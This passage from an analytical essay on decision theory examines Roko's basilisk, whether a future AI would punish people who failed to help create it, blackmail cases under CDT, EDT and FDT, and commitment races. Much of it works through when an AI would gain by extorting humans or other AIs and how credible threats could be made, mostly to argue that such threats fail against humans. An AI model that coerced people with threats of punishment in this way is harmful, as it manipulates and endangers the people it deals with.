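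This rule permits her either to refuse or to pay, so it gives her no reason to refuse. Tarsney thinks it is correct to permit both. On the view he now defends, rationality rules out complete fanaticism and also a complete refusal to let small shifts in probability outweigh certain gains. Between those extremes, you may maximise expected utility with any limits you like, or leave some preferences unsettled until you have to choose. Unlike a person with imprecise credences, you could know the exact probability of a threat and still have no settled preference between paying and refusing. Tarsney recognises that this view may seem to offer too little guidance, but he thinks background uncertainty provides a good deal more. Given that uncertainty, he estimates, a donor with $3,500 is probably required to fund work against human extinction rather than save one life for certain, even though the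 money would change the risk only minutely.

Tarsney's view does not require every precaution. At any moment, you might be carrying an unknown pathogen that will end humanity if you pass it on. If the future is valuable enough, maximising expected value could oblige you to avoid restaurants for ever and wear full protective equipment to work. Tarsney's view allows you to go out to dinner, because the precautions would be very burdensome and would reduce the risk by too little to become dominant.

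## Whether a future agent would carry out its threat

The less likely an agent is to punish a refusal, the more freely its target may refuse, even under a rule as permissive as Tarsney's. The last of the four conditions for a refusal to lead to harm is that the agent carries out its threat, and the probability of this matters most when nobody has stated the threat. Roko's AI would have to use resources to punish people for something they failed to do before it existed.

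### Roko's argument

Roko's post of July 2010 was about a goal that Yudkowsky had suggested for a superintelligence. Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is his name for a hypothetical algorithm that would pursue human goals while allowing for moral progress. Roko asked what an AI with this goal would do if it also followed a logical decision theory. His reasoning, as LessWrong records it, runs roughly as follows:

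1. An AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated values would do enormous good, so it would want people to create it as soon as possible.
2. People who know about the risk of human extinction could bring this about sooner by giving more money.
3. Some of them would give more if they expected the AI to punish them for holding back.
4. They can expect this only if they can work out what the AI will do. Those who have thought about this very argument are in the best position to do so.
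5. An AI that follows a logical decision theory can commit itself to punishing them, and their prediction of its conduct then influences them before it exists.
6. The AI would accept the suffering of a few people as the price of a benefit to everyone else. Roko called this unjust but "oh-so-very utilitarian".
7. It would therefore punish people who knew about the risk and did not give all their disposable income.
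8. An AI that does this is bad for people by their own values, so nobody should build one with this goal.

The last step makes the argument an objection to Yudkowsky's proposal. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring the developers an angry mob rather than more donations, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Later readers often thought he was recommending obedience. *Roko's basilisk*, an article from the sceptical website RationalWiki, compares the argument to Pascal's wager and says it suggests that people should support developing such an AI.

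The mob is also a problem for the third step, because the AI might gain nothing from a threat that turns some people into donors and others into opponents.

Yudkowsky attacked the sixth step, denying that an AI of this kind could count as friendly or utilitarian, because torture and blackmail conflict with common human values. Roko could answer that people's extrapolated values might approve of means that most of us now find repugnant. But then his last step needs a further argument, since he would be rejecting the AI for acting on the values we would hold after more reflection.

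Most people who worry about the argument today have dropped CEV. In April 2026, a user who had asked that January for a decisive reason to dismiss such threats posted a version that replaces Roko's benevolent AI with one that has almost any goal and wants to exist so that it can pursue that goal. Appealing to human values doesn't answer this version. But the argument still needs the fifth step, which infers that an AI would punish people from the claim that it would benefit from being feared.

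### Alice and Bob

The fifth step grew out of work on the prisoner's dilemma. In LessWrong's example, two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so two followers of causal decision theory (CDT) defect and get $1 each. They defect even against exact copies of themselves, although the copies are bound to make the same move and could have had $10 each. Two followers of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory cooperate if both know that they both follow it.

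The players can be far apart in space or time, since neither has to affect the other. Roko noticed that this ability to keep an agreement with somebody you never meet might also let you threaten them. An agent that can bind itself to keep a promise that no longer benefits it can also bind itself to carry out a costly threat.

For example, suppose Alice can read Bob's program before he exists. Bob wants her to leave him $1,000, and if she leaves him nothing, his program will do something as bad for her as losing $5,000. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she pays to avoid the larger loss. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anybody will ever run the program, her expected loss from not paying is $500, so she keeps her money.

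Alice doesn't need an unusual decision theory to conclude that she should pay. Her payment comes first and affects what Bob's program does, so a follower of CDT who had read the code would pay too. This suggests that the basilisk could threaten even people who reject the theories behind it, although Slate said in 2014 that it could threaten only those who accept them. The unusual theory is needed to explain why anything would end up with a program like Bob's.

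### What punishing would gain

If Bob follows CDT, Alice can ignore him, because his code shows that he would see nothing to gain from punishing a choice she had already made. He might still punish her publicly to frighten people who still have a choice to make, but that would be an ordinary threat to those people, and he would have to let them know about it.

An AI that started with CDT might change its own decision theory. In the January 2026 discussion, one user argued that such an AI would have good reason to become an agent that keeps its agreements, because other agents would then deal with it. But it would judge the change by its effects, which all lie in the future, so it would have no reason to start honouring threats against people who had already made their choices. The questioner replied that an AI might adopt a logical decision theory before it became superintelligent. The other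 user answered that learning about a theory doesn't mean following it. Neither could say which theory a superintelligence would follow, so the probability that it has any motive to punish past choices is quite uncertain.

Suppose the AI follows a logical decision theory, and so treats Alice's prediction as dependent on its own policy. If Alice predicts accurately, she pays when the AI's policy is to punish and keeps her money when it isn't. Punishing then has a purpose, but only because a different policy would have led her to a different prediction.

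A threatener would do better still if the target complied and it never had to punish anyone. In a 2014 statement on Reddit, Yudkowsky compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, where you do best if the other player trusts you and cooperates while you defect. For the AI, defecting means letting people believe in the punishment and then not using any resources to carry it out.

The table gives invented values for an AI and one target. If she helps, the AI gains 100 units and she loses 10. If the AI punishes her, it loses 1 unit and she loses 1,000.

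| | She helps | She does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI would punish her** | AI +100, target −10 | AI −1, target −1,000 |
| **The AI is bluffing** | AI +100, target −10 | AI 0, target 0 |

If she helps, the AI gets 100 whether it was bluffing or would have punished her. If she doesn't, it gets 1 more by bluffing than by punishing her. Being a real punisher is therefore better for the AI only if it gets her to help when she otherwise wouldn't.

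Let f be the probability that she helps if the AI would follow through, and b the probability that she helps if it is bluffing. Let V be the value of her help to the AI and C the cost of punishing her. Following through is worth f × V − (1 − f) × C, and bluffing is worth b × V. The AI does better by following through only if

(f − b) × V > (1 − f) × C

The target's help matters here only to the extent that a real intention to punish makes it more likely. This resembles her own test for when to comply, in which the harm mattered only to the extent that complying made it less likely.

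Alice can read Bob's code, so she helps him if he would really punish her and ignores him if he is bluffing, which makes f 1 and b 0. Following through is worth 100 to Bob, and bluffing is worth nothing. Carol has read about the basilisk online and is frightened enough to help with a probability of 0.3. She can't read the AI's code, so this probability is the same whether or not the AI would punish her. Following through is worth 30 − 0.7 = 29.3 and bluffing is worth 30, so the AI gains a good deal from Carol's fear but has no reason to punish her.

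### What the target would need to know

For f to exceed b, the target's decision has to depend on what the AI would really do. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that "literally nobody on Earth, including me" had the knowledge needed to expose themselves to this kind of blackmail, even if they tried. His own theory requires the players in a prisoner's dilemma to know certain things about each other, but those players both want to cooperate, and a person facing a blackmailer has no such interest in being easy to deal with. He asked why anyone would work so hard to understand an AI that it gained a reason to hurt them.

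*Worrying less about acausal extortion* (Raemon, 2023), a guide for people distressed by the idea, says that modelling an AI in enough detail to make a specific, conditional deal with it would take a lot of computing power. Raemon would want at least a planet-sized brain before trying, but more or less admits that this size is a guess. The guide adds that a human vaguely imagining a future AI does not count.

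A commenter there adds that someone can understand a decision theory deeply without implementing it. Carol may understand every step of Roko's argument and still decide whether to donate by looking at her bank balance. Her choice then depends on the AI's policy even less than her beliefs do.

Simulating the AI may not be the only way to learn its policy, however. Raemon quotes Andrew Critch, who argues that distant civilisations would reach agreements through short proofs about one another instead of simulations. If A simulates B, and B is simulating A, the simulations nest without end, whereas a proof can stop. Critch points to a result called Payor's lemma. Write □x for "there is a proof of x", and let x be the claim that both sides cooperate. Suppose both sides are built so that they cooperate once they can prove that a proof of cooperation would be enough to bring it about. In symbols,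 □(□x → x) → x. Cooperation then follows in a few lines:

1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well, as a matter of plain logic.
2. So if there is a proof of x, there is a proof of □x → x. That is, □x → □(□x → x).
3. Combining this with the way the two sides are built gives □x → x.
4. The previous line now has a proof, so □(□x → x) holds.
5. By the way the two sides are built, x follows.

The proof doesn't require either side to model the other's whole mind, but each side must first establish a fact about how both are built. Alice could do this by reading Bob's code. Carol can't establish it, because she has neither the AI's code nor an exact description of her own decision-making to offer it. The proof therefore doesn't strengthen the case for the basilisk, although one anxious reader of the guide said it made the idea scarier. Critch uses the argument to support agreements and norms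 that many civilisations could accept, and he thinks people should reason about those instead of about one hostile partner.

### What Yudkowsky said in 2010 and 2014

Yudkowsky's first response, a comment under Roko's post, is the main reason outsiders believed he accepted the argument. He called Roko an idiot and told him, in capital letters, not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences considering whether to blackmail him, because only this could give them a motive to follow through. He said the right course was obviously to ignore all such blackmail, although nobody had yet proved this formally. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about such superintelligences knew enough detail to give them a motive, and he wasn't sure that he did himself. He then deleted the post and banned the subject, both to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences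 a motive.

Taken literally, the comment claims that a blackmailer would have a reason to act if somebody modelled it well enough. This agrees with the inequality above, where a large difference between f and b can make punishment worthwhile. The comment doesn't say that Roko or anyone else had met this condition. But its closing explanation for puzzled readers says that Roko had done something that potentially gave superintelligences more of a motive to do evil things, and people understandably read this as belief.

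Yudkowsky said in 2014 that the basilisk did not work, so far as he knew, and had not caught anybody. The most obvious obstacle, he said, was that an AI gains nothing by punishing people for what they have already done. He granted that this relies on causal decision theory (CDT), and that most challenges to CDT's verdict on the prisoner's dilemma, including his own, also cast doubt on this obstacle. He therefore put more weight on the knowledge the target would need and on the AI's preference for bluffing over carrying out its threat. He said there were other obstacles, which he would not describe in case someone found a way around them.

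Yudkowsky explained that he deleted Roko's post because of concerns about information hazards, meaning information that can harm the people who learn it. He wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about an AI based on CEV. But he had at once generalised from Roko's scenario to a whole class of similar ones, and he thought that some unknown variant might be dangerous. He believed that reading about them could not benefit anyone, so he saw no reason to keep the post, however improbable the danger. He was also indignant that Roko had published the idea despite thinking it might really work. He called his own outburst foolish and regretted not having made clear that he thought Roko was wrong.

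Yudkowsky's account is consistent with the doubts in his original comment, though a sceptic may discount it because he gave it four years later, when the affair had become an embarrassment. The deletion is therefore poor evidence that he accepted Roko's argument, but it shows that in 2010 he thought some related argument had a real chance of working. His undisclosed objections should count for little either way, because nobody else can check them.

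RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* concedes that neither Yudkowsky nor the community endorses the conclusion, but says they endorse almost all of the premises. That fairly describes their interest in superintelligence and logical decision theories, but they reject the assumption that a human's choice depends on a future AI's real policy, and the conclusion does not follow without it. Raemon claims to know roughly 100 people who take agreements between causally separate agents seriously and are not worried about extortion.

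### Would a rough model be enough?

The questioner of January 2026 suspected that the target might not need a detailed model. This idea has some merit. In Newcomb's problem, a player who treats her choice as linked to the demon's prediction should take one box as long as the demon is right more than 50.05% of the time. With the basilisk, the human is the predictor, and the AI is the player deciding whether to give something up for the sake of a prediction already made.

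Suppose a target has probability a of guessing correctly whether the AI would punish her, whichever kind of AI it is, and helps only if she guesses that it would. Then f is a and b is 1 − a. With the values in the table, following through is worthwhile for the AI once a exceeds about 50.25%. If the AI lost only 0.01 by punishing, the threshold would fall to about 50.0025%. A commenter on Raemon's guide raised a similar objection, asking why an AI shouldn't torture people if doing so made them even slightly more likely to cooperate. The April post adds that an AI could lose less by carrying out the threat in only a small, randomly chosen fraction of possible worlds.

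These points show that the target's model need not be good and that what the AI would lose by punishing is a weak safeguard. They don't show that anyone can tell a punisher from a bluffer better than chance. Somebody who is sure that the AI will punish her would be right about every real punisher and wrong about every bluffer. Her f and b are both 1, and the AI loses nothing by bluffing. To give it an incentive to punish, she has to be at least slightly less inclined to help a bluffer than a punisher. But the information behind her guess, mostly blog posts and her own imagination, would be the same in both cases.

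The April post answers that nearly all of a superintelligence's mind has no bearing on whether to punish. The only part that does is the short argument its human reader has already understood. On this view, since both follow the same argument, they must reach the same conclusion. The AI could discard that conclusion only if it were incorrect, in which case the human was mistaken to draw it.

An AI that follows the shared argument past the point where punishment looks useful will notice that a bluff would bring in just as much help from anyone who can't detect it, and would use fewer resources. A human can follow the argument that far too. If both reach the same conclusion, it will be that the AI would bluff, so the human has no reason to help. The AI might then wish it could make its threat believable, but the human would still have no way to check whether the threat was real.

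The April post also appeals to the number of people who remain frightened after hearing the counterarguments. Some of them will presumably act on their fear, so the AI can expect the threat to work. Carol's case is a reply to this argument. Widespread fear raises f and b together, which increases the AI's income but doesn't change the difference between them. It could even weaken the motive to punish, since an AI that people fear anyway has less to gain by actually being dangerous.

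One indication of how small the difference might be comes from an earlier argument, recalled by a user in the January discussion, about whether a superintelligence could push the odds below about one in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, had answered flatly that it could, because it would know that the human had no way of telling. As with the particle colliders, a figure like this is only as reliable as the argument behind it, and the argument here is a few sentences long. A more cautious conclusion is that nobody has described a mechanism that would make the difference positive. Nobody has ruled out a negative difference either, which could arise if, for instance, a real punisher left traces in its design that provoked people to stop it.

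The questioner still feared having thought about the subject for so long that some dependence already existed. The reply was that thinking capable of creating such a dependence would look like mathematics, with a specific AI architecture and a calculation of what it could infer about its reader, and that worrying in general terms is far from this. Raemon concludes that thinking about the threat is a waste of time if the threat can't work on humans, and would be the very thing that made it work if it could.

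Another reader suggested settling the theoretical question by writing a program, at least in outline, for an agent that reasons its way into being blackmailed by another agent it has never met, and then checking whether each step is valid. The April post argues entirely in prose. LessWrong's account, on the other side, acknowledges that no one has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. Neither side has a proof, and those who think the threat works on humans also lack a worked example.

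### Threats between advanced AIs

Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, agrees with Yudkowsky that extortion of humans by future AIs probably doesn't work. In a comment on Raemon's guide, he says he is still quite worried about what happens after people develop advanced AI, whether or not its goals match ours. The argument that protects humans would then no longer apply.

The reason is the difference between f and b. Two AIs might be able to inspect each other's programs, or prove things about them, as Alice does with Bob. If the target can reliably tell whether a threatener would punish or is bluffing, the threatener has a reason to be the kind that would punish. Yudkowsky's 2014 statement is compatible with this, since he allowed that two AIs with strong enough knowledge of each other might overcome the problem of trust, although he was describing AIs that both wanted to cooperate.

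People could suffer from such a threat without having thought about it. If an AI acts on behalf of humans and cares about their welfare, another AI can threaten it by threatening to harm them. Carol's ignorance would not protect her then, because the AI representing her would know about the threat and decide whether to give in. Dai thinks that fully understanding the danger requires answers to philosophical problems that we probably won't solve soon without superintelligent help.

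Better knowledge can also help the target of a threat. If Bob can read Alice's program as easily as she reads his, he can find out whether she would ever give in.

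## Refusing as a policy

If Bob learns that Alice would never give in, he gains nothing by threatening her. But if he threatens her anyway, by mistake or out of spite, a small payment would save her from a large loss, and her reputation for refusing has already failed to deter him. The best response to a threat can therefore differ from the best policy to hold before anyone makes one. Decision theorists disagree about which should guide her once the threat arrives.

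### A program that is already running

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the decision theories on a case from Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her target $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it. Because she fears the exposure, she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. Her predictions are perfect. The target learns by letter that the program is running.

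- Under causal decision theory (CDT), she takes the running program as given. Paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000, so she pays.
- Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she also starts from the fact that she has the letter. Given the letter, paying goes with a loss of $1,000 and refusing with a loss of $1,000,000, so she pays.
- Under functional decision theory (FDT), she asks what would follow if her decision procedure responded to such letters by paying, and what would follow if it responded by refusing. If it pays, the blackmailer foresees this, starts the program and collects $1,000. If it refuses, the blackmailer foresees that too and never starts the program. Refusing costs nothing, so she refuses.

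Against a perfect predictor, a follower of FDT never receives the letter, while followers of CDT and EDT lose $1,000 each.

Real blackmailers sometimes wrongly expect a refuser to pay. If this one does so with probability e, a policy of refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so refusing is cheaper if e is below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, the error rate is 0.09%, so refusing costs $900 on average. A follower of FDT then refuses even after she has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay at an error rate of 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110, so they presumably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

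More generally, if payment costs c and always prevents a harm of H, refusing is the better policy only if

(how often refusers face the threat) ÷ (how often payers face it) < c/H

The greater the harm relative to the payment, the more effective refusal has to be as a deterrent. If the harm is a trillion times the payment, genuine threats must be more than a trillion times rarer against people who refuse than against people who pay. No plausible deterrent is effective enough when the stake is 3^^^^3 lives, so deterrence alone does not justify refusing Pascal's mugger.

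### A letter about termites

Soares and Fallenstein also devised XOR blackmail, a case in which EDT leads people to pay somebody who cannot hurt them. "XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two". Soares and Levinstein (2017) use the case as their main argument against EDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if either she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. The letter explains this rule.

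| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| **She would pay** | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| **She would refuse** | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Suppose she receives the letter and follows EDT. If she pays, she can be sure that she has no termites, and if she refuses, she can be sure that she has them. She therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites, and the predictor collects $1,000 from every payer whose house has none. If one house in a hundred has termites, people who would pay lose an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990, while people who would refuse lose an average of $10,000.

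In the compliance inequality, the difference between p_r and p_c is 1 for EDT and 0 for CDT. A follower of CDT refuses because paying can't affect the infestation. A follower of FDT refuses because her policy affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has an infestation.

Defenders of EDT answer the older smoking case with the tickle defence. A smoker can already infer from her craving whether she probably has the lesion, so smoking gives her no further evidence of it. Soares and Levinstein prefer the termite case partly because this defence fails there. Even a woman with perfect self-knowledge pays, because given the letter, she cannot both pay and have termites.

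A follower of EDT would do better to choose a policy before any letter arrives. At that point, being a refuser is no evidence of termites, so she can see that refusing costs $990 less on average and would want to commit herself to it. She goes wrong only by evaluating her options after reading the letter. David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but think Newcomb's problem was the wrong example, since followers of FDT also take one box there and are not hiding from bad news.

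### Giving in some of the time

A target can also give in to some threats and refuse others at random. Let g be what the threatener gains if she complies, k what he loses by carrying out the threat, and x the probability that she complies. On average, each threat earns him

x × g − (1 − x) × k

His average payoff is negative when x is below k/(g + k). If g is 100 and k is 25, the threshold is 25/125, or 0.2. If a target gives in 19% of the time, he loses an average of 1.25 per threat (19 − 20.25), so he does better not to threaten her.

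The blackmailer with the program gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the program publishes, so she breaks even when the target pays just over 99.9% of the time. The target can therefore pay 99.9% of the time and still make blackmail unprofitable. The table compares three policies, assuming that the blackmailer acts whenever she expects a profit and in 1% of the cases where she doesn't expect one. That 1% includes mistaken predictions and blackmailers who don't care about profit.

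| Target's policy | Blackmailer's average result per threat | Target's average loss per threat | Target's average loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | Gains $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Pay 99.9% of the time | Loses $1 | $1,999 | About $20 |
| Never pay | Loses $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

Paying most of the time deters the same blackmailers as never paying, and costs the target far less when deterrence fails. The margin in the middle row is thin, since a blackmailer who slightly overestimates her chances of being paid will go ahead. If the target paid 99% of the time, the blackmailer would lose $9,010 on average, and the target would lose about $110 overall.

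This policy works only if three conditions hold. The target has to know roughly what the threatener stands to gain and lose. She has to refuse when the random draw requires it, even though paying would then leave her much better off. And the threatener must be unable to predict the draw, or he would threaten her only when she was going to pay.

If the threatener loses almost nothing by carrying out his threat, the target has to refuse almost every time to make the threat unprofitable. If g is 100 and k is 0.01, she can comply at most about once in 10,000 times. For the AI in the earlier table, which gains 100 from help and loses 1 by punishing, the limit is just under 1%. If k is zero, any chance of compliance makes the threat profitable. If the threatener enjoys doing harm, k is negative, and he gains by threatening even people who never comply.

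A stranger who bluffs to get five dollars from you and then disappears loses nothing if you refuse. If you give in to one such stranger in a thousand, each bluff earns half a cent on average, and only the effort of making the threat discourages strangers from trying.

### Dividing ten dollars

The ultimatum game raises the same problem without any blackmail. One player proposes a division of $10, and the other accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, both get nothing. Once she is offered $1, she does better to accept than to reject, so a proposer who expects her to reason this way keeps $9. She could make an even split his best choice with a known policy of rejecting every offer below $5. But she would then get nothing from a proposer who demanded $6 because he was stubborn or thought it fair.

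Yudkowsky's solution is to accept unfair offers with a probability just low enough to make them less profitable than a fair one. If the proposer demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so he averages slightly less than the $5 he would get by offering an even split. She averages about $3.33. If he demands $9, she accepts with a probability just under 5/9. He gains nothing by announcing in advance that he will never take less than $6, because the announcement doesn't change her probability of accepting.

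The same formula covers this game and blackmail. Let f be what the other party would get by behaving fairly. A demand is unprofitable if x × g − (1 − x) × k is less than f, or

x < (f + k)/(g + k)

For the demand of $6, f is 5, g is 6 and k is zero, which gives 5/6. A blackmailer who leaves you alone gets nothing from you, so f is zero and the formula reduces to k/(g + k).

Both players need some idea of what is fair, and they may disagree. If he sincerely thinks he deserves $6 and she thinks he deserves $5, they lose the whole $10 slightly more than one time in six. They lose less than they would in a feud, but they still lose money even though both mean to be reasonable.

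### When the threat has already come

Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, calls the advice of functional decision theory (FDT) on blackmail insane in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In Schwarz's example, you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is an extremely reliable but imperfect predictor, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. A follower of FDT refuses because people who refuse seldom receive such demands, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

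If ruin means losing $1,000,000, a follower of FDT refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than one refuser in a million by mistake. At higher error rates she pays, as Schwarz recommends. FDT and Schwarz therefore disagree only about cases in which refusal is an extremely effective deterrent but has failed.

The two sides also measure success differently. Suppose the blackmailer with the program faces 10,000 people who would pay and 10,000 who would refuse, and threatens refusers by mistake at a rate of 0.0009. The payers lose $1,000 each, or $10 million in all. Nine refusers receive the letter and lose $1,000,000 each, or $9 million in all. Refusers do better as a group, yet each of those nine would have saved $999,000 by paying. Schwarz compares people in the same situation, and on that measure followers of CDT do better. He grants that an engineer designing an agent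 should also count the threats it will never receive, but points out that the best design would depend on the agent's environment, since somebody might set out to punish followers of FDT.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory is safe from a person who punishes its followers. They claim only that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does in the dilemma at hand, not on how she reasons. But they have no formal definition of fairness, and a real threatener need not be fair. If one hurt all known refusers without demanding anything from them, a reputation for refusing would be dangerous.

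*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), by the philosopher William MacAskill, gives a harsher example. You must take one of two open boxes. You can see a bomb in Left, which will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, simulated you to predict your choice. If she predicted that you would take Right, she put a bomb in Left; otherwise, she put nothing there. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

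Under FDT, you take Left and burn. A policy of taking Left saves you $100 in almost every case and kills you once in 10²⁴, so it is worth following unless you value avoiding this death at more than 10²⁶ dollars. MacAskill thinks this choice violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the best option if you know exactly what each one will bring.

Abram Demski, who defends a closely related theory, replies that we should evaluate policies by their expected utility before anyone looks in the box. He thinks a decision problem is incomplete until we know how people come to face it, and almost everyone with a policy of taking Left finds it empty. MacAskill objects that this would make you ignore what you learn. If you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but tasted both and preferred hummus, you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that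 a policy is a rule for responding to information, and that even before the tasting, "choose whichever I turn out to like" has a higher expected utility than "choose avocado regardless".

Demski's answer works for the sandwich case, but it works less well for the person looking at the bomb, who has to die for the sake of cases she knows are not hers. However, Guaranteed Payoffs also has an awkward consequence, in a case from Parfit. A driver will rescue a traveller from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him when they reach town. Once she is in town, she knows that keeping the money is better for her, so the principle requires her to keep it, and a driver who can predict this will leave her to die.

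### Predictors that do not model you

The argument for refusing assumes that the threatener's prediction depends on how you reason. MacAskill points out that predictors often use cruder information. A predictor might do better than chance in Newcomb's problem just by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Your reasoning doesn't influence such a prediction, so a follower of FDT should treat it as a correlation and take both boxes.

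Blackmail works the same way. If a blackmailer writes to everyone in a town because most people there pay, your refusal would hardly have changed her plans, so a follower of FDT who knows this will pay. The townspeople could still deter her if they all refused, but each would need some reason to think the others will refuse too.

Predictors range from one who knows your nationality to one who simulates your brain, and MacAskill complains that somewhere along this range a tiny change in the predictor must reverse FDT's advice. A sudden change of advice need not be a problem in itself. In the blackmail case, FDT's advice changes at an error rate of 0.1%, but paying and refusing cost the same at that point, so the choice matters little. MacAskill's cases are more troubling because a great deal of money can depend on whether the predictor counts as running your algorithm. A defender could say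 that dependence comes in degrees, but would then have to explain how to measure it.

He doubts that there is always a fact to measure. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever yours shows none, and none wherever yours shows one. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the calculator works out the result and then flips its sign. If it has the opposite meaning there, the calculator does exactly what yours does. Which calculation it performs depends on how people read the display. Whether a blackmailer's model of you runs your decision procedure may depend on interpretation in the same way.

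Critics also object that FDT requires imagining a fixed function giving a different output, a drawback Yudkowsky and Soares concede. MIRI, the research institute where they developed the theory, compares this to asking how the world would look if 1 or 2 were the largest number in the set {1, 2, 3}. Schwarz notes that anything follows from a false mathematical claim. If "FDT recommends paying" is such a claim, it implies both that the blackmailer writes to you and that she doesn't.

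Schwarz would rather suppose "I am the kind of agent who refuses", an ordinary claim that could be true or false. This would also avoid an odd result he derives from FDT. In his example, you know that having children would make you miserable, and you believe your father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, so under FDT you should have them and be miserable. With Schwarz's supposition, you would consider only your own disposition and not your father's choice.

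His version is enough for ordinary blackmail, where we could in principle count how often refusers and payers receive threats. We have no such counts for an agent that nobody has observed.

### Binding yourself in advance

Followers of CDT can often get the benefits of refusing by committing to refuse before the blackmailer acts. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a follower of CDT would pay for the chance to do this. Against a perfect predictor, the commitment is worth up to $1,000. Against a predictor with an error rate of 0.0009, it is worth up to $100, the difference between losing $1,000 and losing $900.

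For example, the target could sign a contract to forfeit $2 million if she ever pays a blackmailer. Paying would then cost her $2,001,000 and refusing $1,000,000, so even CDT would lead her to refuse. The blackmailer must know about the contract, and the target must have no easy way to cancel it.

Schwarz suggests changing what the agent cares about. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in can refuse while following CDT. In the case of the program, she would have to value her pride at more than $999,000. But pride and contracts can both be too rigid. If blackmailers threatened 1% of refusers by mistake, refusing would cost $10,000 on average, while paying would cost only $1,000. A follower of FDT would switch to paying, but a proud person or one bound by the contract would still refuse.

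MacAskill prefers a compromise like the one causal decision theorists can adopt in Newcomb's problem. On this view, the right disposition may be to refuse, even though the right act once the threat arrives is to pay. Anyone who really acquires this disposition gets the same practical result as someone who follows FDT. But if she can drop it when the threat arrives, a good predictor will know that and make the threat.

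A commitment cannot help if the prediction came first. Suppose a blackmailer studied her target last year and decided then whether to make a threat. Signing a contract today cannot change that decision, so a target who follows CDT has no reason to sign. A target who follows FDT refuses anyway, because he treats last year's prediction as depending on the procedure he is using now. If the agent does not yet exist, a commitment made today comes before any decision it will make. CDT is therefore less of a handicap against a future AI than against a predictor who has already decided, provided the AI can find out about the commitment and would be deterred by it.

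### Threat or trade?

To refuse threats as a policy, you have to distinguish them from offers to trade, which can be worded the same way. Suppose your neighbour plans a noisy workshop that would cost you $200 in lost sleep, and she offers to drop the plan for $100. If the workshop would earn her $50, she will build it unless you pay. Paying then leaves you $100 and her $50 better off, so her offer is a trade. If the workshop would lose her $50 and she drew up the plans only to get money out of you, her offer is a threat, and she would abandon the plan if she knew you would refuse.

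In the earlier notation, k is 50 when the offer is a threat and −50 when it is a trade. A useful test is to ask what the other party would do if she were certain you would never pay. The blackmailer would leave her program alone, so refusing is a good policy, whereas Parfit's driver would leave the traveller in the desert, so paying him is better. A follower of FDT makes this comparison automatically and doesn't need a separate definition of a threat. By this test, a warning also describes something you cannot deter, because the harm will come whatever the speaker expects you to do. Roko's AI would be making a threat, since it would have no reason to punish people if it knew nobody could be frightened into helping.

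The test is hard to apply when the other party can hide her motives. Your neighbour has an incentive to claim that the workshop would be profitable even if it wouldn't be. If you believe her too easily, you will end up paying in response to threats, but if you never believe her, you will miss good trades and be kept awake by the noise. You may also disagree about who should bear the burden of the noise, and each see the other's demand as extortion.

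She could even turn a threat into something that looks like a trade. Suppose she buys equipment that makes the workshop profitable, but only to make you pay her to leave it unused. She really will build if you refuse. Other neighbours may learn to do the same if you pay, but if you refuse because of why she bought the equipment, you will suffer the noise.

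## Commitment races and ways to make threats less harmful

A reputation for refusing deters a threatener only if he hears of it before he commits to carrying out his threat. He therefore has a reason to commit early, and his target has a reason to commit to refusing even earlier. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the risks of advanced AI, argued that this can become a race in which both sides commit before thinking the matter through. He called this the commitment races problem.

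### A game of chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each chooses whether to dare or to swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give the game these payoffs:

| | Bob dares | Bob swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice dares** | −9 each | Alice 5, Bob 1 |
| **Alice swerves** | Alice 1, Bob 5 | 3 each |

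If Alice throws her steering wheel out of the window and Bob sees it, he does best to swerve, and she gets 5. If Bob throws his out first and Alice sees it, she swerves and gets 1. Knowing what Bob has done is therefore a disadvantage for her, because he gains from his commitment only if she learns of it and responds sensibly.

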